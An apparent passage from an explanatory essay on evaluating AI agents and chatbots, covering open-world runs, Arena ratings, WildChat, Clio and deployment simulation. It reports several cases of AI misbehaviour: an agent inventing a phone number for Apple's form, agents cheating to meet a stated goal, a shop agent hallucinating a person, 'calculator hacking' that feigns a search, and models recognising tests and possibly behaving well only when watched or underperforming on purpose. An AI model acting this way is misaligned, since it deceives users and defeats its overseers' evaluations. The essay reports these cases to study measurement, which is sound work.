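A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two Anthropic models and has no group working without AI. Researchers randomly assigned people to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

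Participants in this design don't have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks, and METR could repeat it whenever a new model comes out. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with using no model. The 1.8 also comes from a single task where success is unusually easy to measure, since anyone can time a program, and the advantage could be quite different in work that is harder to check.

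## Single long tasks carried out in the real world

METR's pilot gave people one programming task and eight hours. Other researchers give an AI agent one task and leave it to work for days or weeks, often on live websites or with real customers. They then read closely what it did. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. Such tests are naturalistic but not ecological in nost's sense, because the agent is not trained with rewards for succeeding at them.

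### Why benchmarks can be wrong in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. If a task is precise enough for a program to grade, developers can also train on it, and some benchmark platforms double as reinforcement learning platforms. Developers can therefore raise an agent's score without improving its work outside the test by as much. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult, such as vague instructions and websites that change.

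An agent may fail a benchmark task because it encounters a CAPTCHA or exceeds an hourly request limit. A person could clear either obstacle in a minute, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks. Long tasks are also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their first experiment. At that price, a 500-task benchmark would cost $500,000 per model, so benchmark creators choose shorter tasks and smaller budgets.

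A tester needs many tasks to estimate an agent's average performance, but Kapoor and colleagues are more interested in the best an agent can do with a large budget and some human help. They reason that an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and that governments and companies need time to prepare. The average is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent handle their accounts next week.

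They describe open-world evaluations along five dimensions:

1. Openness: the agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system.
2. Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
3. Number of tasks: there are few enough for someone to study each one closely.
4. Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
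5. Method of evaluation: the result comes mainly from reading the agent's logs, the records of its actions and reasoning, and not from a single score.

None of the five is decisive. A project in which an agent built a compiler without internet access still counts, because it was one long task that a researcher followed closely. Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser had real consequences, but its main purpose was to fix the flaws, so Kapoor and colleagues would count it only if someone had systematically documented what the agents did.

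### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because benchmarks already test programming. Publishing an app also involves security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple, and hardly anyone had tested agents on such work.

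The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer for long periods. The agent had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work. The researchers then did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

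In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had intervened five times, but the researchers count only one intervention as avoidable. Apple's rules or the researchers' own safeguards required most of the others, and one was a restart after OpenClaw crashed.

The avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find the login details it had been given earlier. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored key that let it continue without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to poor memory management rather than a lack of capability, since the agent could use the key once it looked in the right place. That seems generous, because keeping track of earlier information is a large part of what makes a ten-day task harder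 than a ten-minute one.

More worryingly, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking for a real one. People noticed this only later, in the logs. The warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged it. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. A benchmark that checked only whether Apple approved the app would have counted the task as a success and missed all these problems.

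The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to development and submission and nearly all the rest to checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to subagents (helper agents that it starts) and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

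Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because a spammer would need to do the eight hours of setup only once and could then submit apps in bulk. The run supports that warning, but it doesn't show how an agent would handle a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections.

### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for C. Carlini, who had once regarded language models as toys, now works at Anthropic.

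Whenever a copy finished a job, a new session started and picked another. To avoid duplicating work, each copy claimed its job by writing a text file in a shared folder. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, the copies wrote 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

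Carlini put most of his effort into the tests the agents used to check their progress, and did not direct the agents from day to day. When they began to break old features while adding new ones, he introduced stricter automatic checks. Compiling Linux was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini's solution was a test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, so the agents could work on different bugs at once.

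The finished compiler had serious weaknesses. Even with every optimization on, its code ran slower than GCC's with every optimization off. The code for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors must fit in 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it uses GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

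People disagreed about the result. Chris Lattner, who has worked on several major compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the blogger Simon Willison (2026). But the first complaint on the project's public list of faults was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program that beginners write. Kapoor and colleagues think such disputes arise because nobody said in advance what the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can make progress for weeks on a well-specified program, but much weaker evidence that the program will be good enough to use.

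The task also suited agents better than most software projects would, because C has a published definition, large test suites already existed, and GCC could supply a correct answer for comparison. The agents had no internet access, but Claude's training text presumably included the source code of other compilers, so the experiment can't show how well Claude would do on a kind of program that nobody had written before.

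Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project, so the result is more informative than most single runs. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world program.

### A shop run by Claude

Nobody can write a complete set of tests in advance for running a shop. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler without telling the agent.

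Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, for less than it had paid. One employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when about 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

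At the end of March 2025, the Claude model running a small shop in Anthropic's office described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain why this behavior started or stopped.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but blamed many of the mistakes on poor tools and on training that made the model too eager to please. The next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), partly tested this explanation. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, took over with software for tracking customers, access to what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

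Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the new agent. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids it. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the system, and they found ways to get things for free.

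The shop's recovery is hard to interpret because the models, tools, instructions and number of agents all changed between the phases, and the customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes, which is plausible, but it never ran the new model with the old tools or the old model with the new ones. Staff who got the agents out of trouble might also have contributed to a good week.

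In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a budget of $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, but also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. A visitor tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie without success, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). That is an improvement on Claudius, though one failed attempt at haggling is weak evidence. Axios also reports that the project's backers will cover rent and operations for three years, so the shop's survival won't show that an agent can run a viable business. By June, the experiment had grown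 to include several stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

### Two research questions

CRUX planned to run a new experiment every one or two months, according to Princeton University, where several of the project's leaders work. In August 2026, CRUX published a much harder test than the iPhone app. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was about the characters, or personas, that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from the data the model was built on. The researchers who wrote the two papers then marked the agents' work as if it had been submitted to a leading conference.

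The papers were unpublished, so an agent could not recall the answers from training or find them online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit to rent processors for experiments.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' initial ideas sensible and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several detectors, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist.

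Both agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors did. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

To check whether the set-up had caused the poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. This agent found a better, real-world dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to produce a new contribution, so the failure was not limited to one model or one piece of software. Both models have since had stronger successors, and the researchers could not test what was then Anthropic's best model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

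The researchers who marked the papers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written them and had spent months on their own approach. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, and they say this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The team published the reviews so that others can judge for themselves.

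No human researcher tackled the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how far the agents fell short of what a person could do in that time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped much, since the agents left money unspent and the main criticisms concerned their choices, not the number of experiments. The point about choices is persuasive, but the unspent money is weaker evidence because different instructions might have led the agents to use their budget better.

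Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators, who study agents professionally, gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, which did not happen.

### Paid work marked at scale

Some tests fall between these case reports and ordinary benchmarks, using realistic jobs but including enough of them to calculate a score. Two such tests appeared in the autumn of 2025 and seemed to contradict each other.

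OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, supplied the necessary files, and produced a finished document for each task. Other professionals then compared the model's version with the human one without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons.

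The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animated videos, architectural drawings and small games. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of jobs. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and most produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects took about 29 hours on average, which leaves more room for a single error to spoil the result, and many required an agent to make and inspect images, sound or three-dimensional models. Kapoor and colleagues cite findings from early 2026 that agents could sustain work on visual computer tasks for only a tenth to a hundredth as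 long as work on text. GDPval's requests also included everything the model needed, whereas finding out what is needed is often part of the job.

Each figure covers only its own selection of jobs, and both come from models that are now more than a year old, so neither measures the share of all paid work that AI could do in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that people often quote GDPval results from a version graded by a language model instead of human experts, which makes it much more like an ordinary benchmark.

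A newer test of this type, ShellBench, consists of 100 everyday office tasks. The agent gets a short request and a realistic jumble of emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in November, in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that agents running on the leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten tasks. An agent that does nine-tenths of a task counts as failing it, so the figure better indicates how often someone would have to finish the work than how much work the agent saved.

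### How far to trust a single run

Open-world evaluations lack most of what makes a benchmark scientific. They usually consist of one run with no control group, and another team could not repeat them exactly. One attempt each is not enough to rank two agents, because the same agent might do better or worse on another attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits, but argue that standardization is one reason benchmark tasks differ from real work. They say open-world evaluations should complement benchmarks, not replace them.

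Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, researchers asked coding agents to train a small neural network to work like a general-purpose computer. The agents met the stated goal by cheating when they worked alone, but one succeeded with a person guiding it. A headline about that success could easily leave out the person's guidance.

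The people who run an experiment usually also report it, and they often work for the company that made the model. They may describe an impressive run in detail and never mention the ones that failed. Internet access is also a problem, because an agent may find a ready-made solution online, and more material will be online when someone repeats the test a year later. Carlini avoided this by cutting off internet access, and Kirgis and colleagues avoided it by choosing unpublished questions.

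Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations in response:

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Have a second agent watch for problems during the run.
5. Do dry runs to find faults in the set-up.
6. Report the cost.

Published logs let outsiders check what the researchers say about a run, though they don't make it repeatable. Logs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful reader will miss things. A monitoring agent might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. None of the six fully deals with unreported failures. To deal with those, researchers would have to announce each experiment before starting it and publish the result whatever happened.

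If an agent completes a task on its only attempt, that is fairly good evidence that its chance of success is above 5%, because an agent with a lower chance would be unlikely to succeed. The agent may still fail far too often for anyone to rely on it. If the researchers made 20 attempts and reported only the best, even an agent with a 5% chance would have produced a success 64% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over several attempts, or per dollar spent, where researchers can afford it.

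By the same reasoning, one failure is evidence only that the chance of success was below about 95% with that model, those tools and those instructions. A different set-up may still succeed. For example, Claudius lost money in spring 2025, but by the end of the year a newer model with better tools was usually making money.

A failure is more informative when researchers know why it happened. If an agent stops because a website blocks it, the run shows almost nothing about its ability. The research agents failed even though they had working tools, money left over, and reviews that identified the main faults in their papers. A second model failed in much the same way. These runs covered only two research questions, but they rule out several common explanations other than a lack of ability.

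## Records of ordinary use

In an open-world evaluation, researchers follow one long task closely. People also give popular chatbots an enormous number of tasks that no researcher chose, and most of those conversations leave a written record.

### Test questions from real conversations

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by putting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. Anyone could use the models free and without an account, in return for permission to publish the conversations. People at about 205,000 network addresses used the site between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details before releasing the data.

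The requests were not much like benchmark questions. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, while coding and mathematics accounted for 6% to 7% each. Because the website was free and anonymous, it also attracted particular kinds of people. A quarter of users' IP addresses were in Russia or China, and at least one of two automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out all of the dataset from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in activity that did not look like conversation.

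Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, turned some of these conversations into a test:

1. They discarded very short and very long messages, conversations of more than five turns, toxic or non-English text, near-duplicates, and all but the last conversation from each device.
2. Three language models rated the difficulty of each remaining task, and the researchers dropped any task that all three found easy.
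3. They sampled 1,500 tasks, keeping the mix of subjects close to the original, and reviewed them by hand. This left 1,024.
4. Two models drafted a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, which the researchers also reviewed.
5. GPT-4-Turbo marked each response from 1 to 10 with the help of the checklist.

One user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, "beautiful and poetic", with plenty of data and references to ancient India. The checklist includes a question about each of these requirements. The average request is 979 characters long, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an earlier test that includes questions like "What is the capital of Australia?"

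The filtering makes the test better at separating models but less like ordinary use. It removes the easy requests that most people make, so a WildBench score doesn't estimate how often a model satisfies its users. WildBench also has no answer key, and a grader using a checklist can more easily confirm that an essay contains data than that the data are true.

### How votes become a rating

Another way to judge answers without a key is to ask the person who wrote the question. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that does this. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitor learns which models they were only after voting. By 22 November 2026, the site's main text ranking had 9.2 million votes on 427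 models (Arena, 2026).

The rating comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a number and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the two models' numbers. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for A over B and 75/25 = 3 for B over C. Under this formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them. If C's number is 0, then B's is ln 3 = 1.10 and A's is ln 4.5 = 1.50. Real votes don't fit this neatly, so a program looks for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable.

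Arena then converts the numbers to a scale of points. In chess ratings, a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, which would put A 261 points above C. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena in November 2026 with 1,527 points. If Arena's points work the same way, it would win 51% of decisive votes against the second-placed model and 55% against the fifteenth. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, would win more than 20% of decisive votes against the leader.

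These narrow margins partly reflect what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, a much weaker model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. An overall rating combines results on requests that test a model's ability with results on many that almost any model can handle. Arena now ranks models separately on expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the total, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

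### What voters reward

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check 160 of the comparisons blind, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who missed factual errors. All of these comparisons were between GPT-4-Turbo and a clearly weaker model, so agreement would probably be lower for two models of similar quality.

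Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the question, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters prefer answers that look impressive to answers that are correct. The 52% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how close the answers in each pair were, but voters do respond to more than correctness. In May 2026, Arena reported that people using one of its voting formats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to its formula to correct for both.

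Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, tracked by network address, became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

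People may also have asked harder questions as they learned what the models could do. The researchers could only partly adjust for this, using labels for each prompt's language, content and difficulty, because the voting records didn't include the prompts themselves. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat while dissatisfaction rose. So votes can support a ranking over time even when users' complaints are poor evidence that a model has got worse.

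### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) accused Arena of favouring large companies. The researchers found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking.

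Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

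The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a large one, though their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated versions were allowed to vary. Arena's estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in.

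A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6 points on the chess scale. The luckiest of 50 identical models should score a little over two standard errors above the average, or about 14 points. But even 11 points would have lifted the fifteenth-placed model level with the sixth in November 2026.

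Versions of a model also differ in real ways, and Arena says part of a benchmark's job is to help companies find their best one. This is reasonable if the version that wins votes also serves users best. Meta's Maverick, a Llama 4 model, reached second place in a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Willison complained that Arena's first replies avoided the issue of companies choosing which scores to publish. In September 2025, Arena began marking such scores as "preliminary" until a model had received enough votes after its release.

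Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 30%. A company can train on these prompts. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because an AI judge marks ArenaHard. The result still shows that task familiarity, which affects exam-style benchmarks, can also affect tests made from real requests.

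### What usage logs can reveal about success

The companies that run chatbots have far more conversations than any public website, but their staff can't read them without invading users' privacy. Anthropic addresses this with a system called Clio, which is explained in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). A language model first describes each conversation in a few words, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details. A program then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Another model checks the summary of each group for private information and grades it from 1 to 5. Analysts see only the groups. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in *Clio* (2024) that private details could still get through if several safeguards failed on the same text.

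Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to match conversations with the tasks that make up different occupations. OpenAI's similar study of ChatGPT uses automatic classifiers to sort messages by purpose. Such studies are good evidence of what people delegate to a model, but much weaker evidence of what the model does well. Suppose that requests to draft a tenancy agreement rise from 10,000 one month to 15,000 the next. The model may have improved, more people may have heard that it can do this, or poor drafts may be making many users ask twice.

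People who keep bringing a model the same kind of work presumably find it useful, but they may be wrong about how much it helps. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and a log of their sessions would have looked like success. Most conversations end without the user saying whether the answer helped. Someone who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a search for failures in 100,000 WildChat transcripts. A transcript can show that an answer contradicts itself or ignores part of the request, but it rarely shows what happened afterwards, such as whether a cover letter led to an interview.

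Agents leave more evidence because they run programs and produce files. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download the result, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. Turning these signals into a fair score has been difficult. One score originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed the method in September, and in October it fixed a similar flaw in a score for recovering from failed commands.

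Logs also contain only what people thought worth asking. A lawyer who assumes that a chatbot can't compare two 300-page contracts won't upload them, so the log will contain no evidence of whether it can. Likewise, a high success rate in the logs may mean that users have learned to avoid tasks the model fails at.

### Models that recognize a test

Records of ordinary use have also become more important because models can often tell a test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from a real user. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled,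 people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests of whether it would misbehave, the model stated that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. They found no such statements in the capability benchmarks, which included competition mathematics and software repairs. The model reasoned about how others would check or oversee its work in 0.12% of real conversations, and more often in every group of tests (0.84% to 76%).

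The evidence that recognising a test distorts results is therefore stronger for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of a dangerous ability, and its score would understate what it can do. Finding no such reasoning in the written record is only partly reassuring, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

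In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute notes that a model may suspect a test because of the task or because of its artificial surroundings. Artificial surroundings are the bigger problem, because if real users set the same task, the model will have the same suspicion in real use and the test remains a fair guide. To tell the two causes apart, the institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

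### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's response was to build tests out of real conversations, a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to search the replies for misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen before.
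4. Treat the rate of each kind as a forecast for the new model after release.
5. Release the model, measure the same rates in real conversations, and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. GPT-5.2 rarely showed signs of recognizing a test in either the replayed conversations or the real ones, and the two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other on all three measures.

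For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had a conventional test using deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one, which they have since addressed.

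Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

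So far, OpenAI has used the method to count misbehaviour. Using it to measure ability would require a grader that can tell, without an answer key, whether the answer to an arbitrary request is right. The sampled requests were also made to an older model, so they will miss any new ability that people had no reason to try. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and OpenAI still considers conventional tests better for risks that are rare but severe.

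### Tests without the private logs

Only the companies can run this test on recent conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used logs of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which cannot be released to the public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private data. The rate predicted from WildChat was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases. That is imprecise, but the rates themselves spanned four orders of magnitude, from very rare to common.

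The forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large for agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, as for other kinds. WildChat's conversations are two to three years older than the ones they were meant to predict, and most are short exchanges without tools. Sheahan and Carroll want the companies to help build newer public collections that include work with agents, and to check them against the companies' private logs. An outside researcher can replay WildChat with any model on sale, but needs the company's help to find out how accurate the result is.
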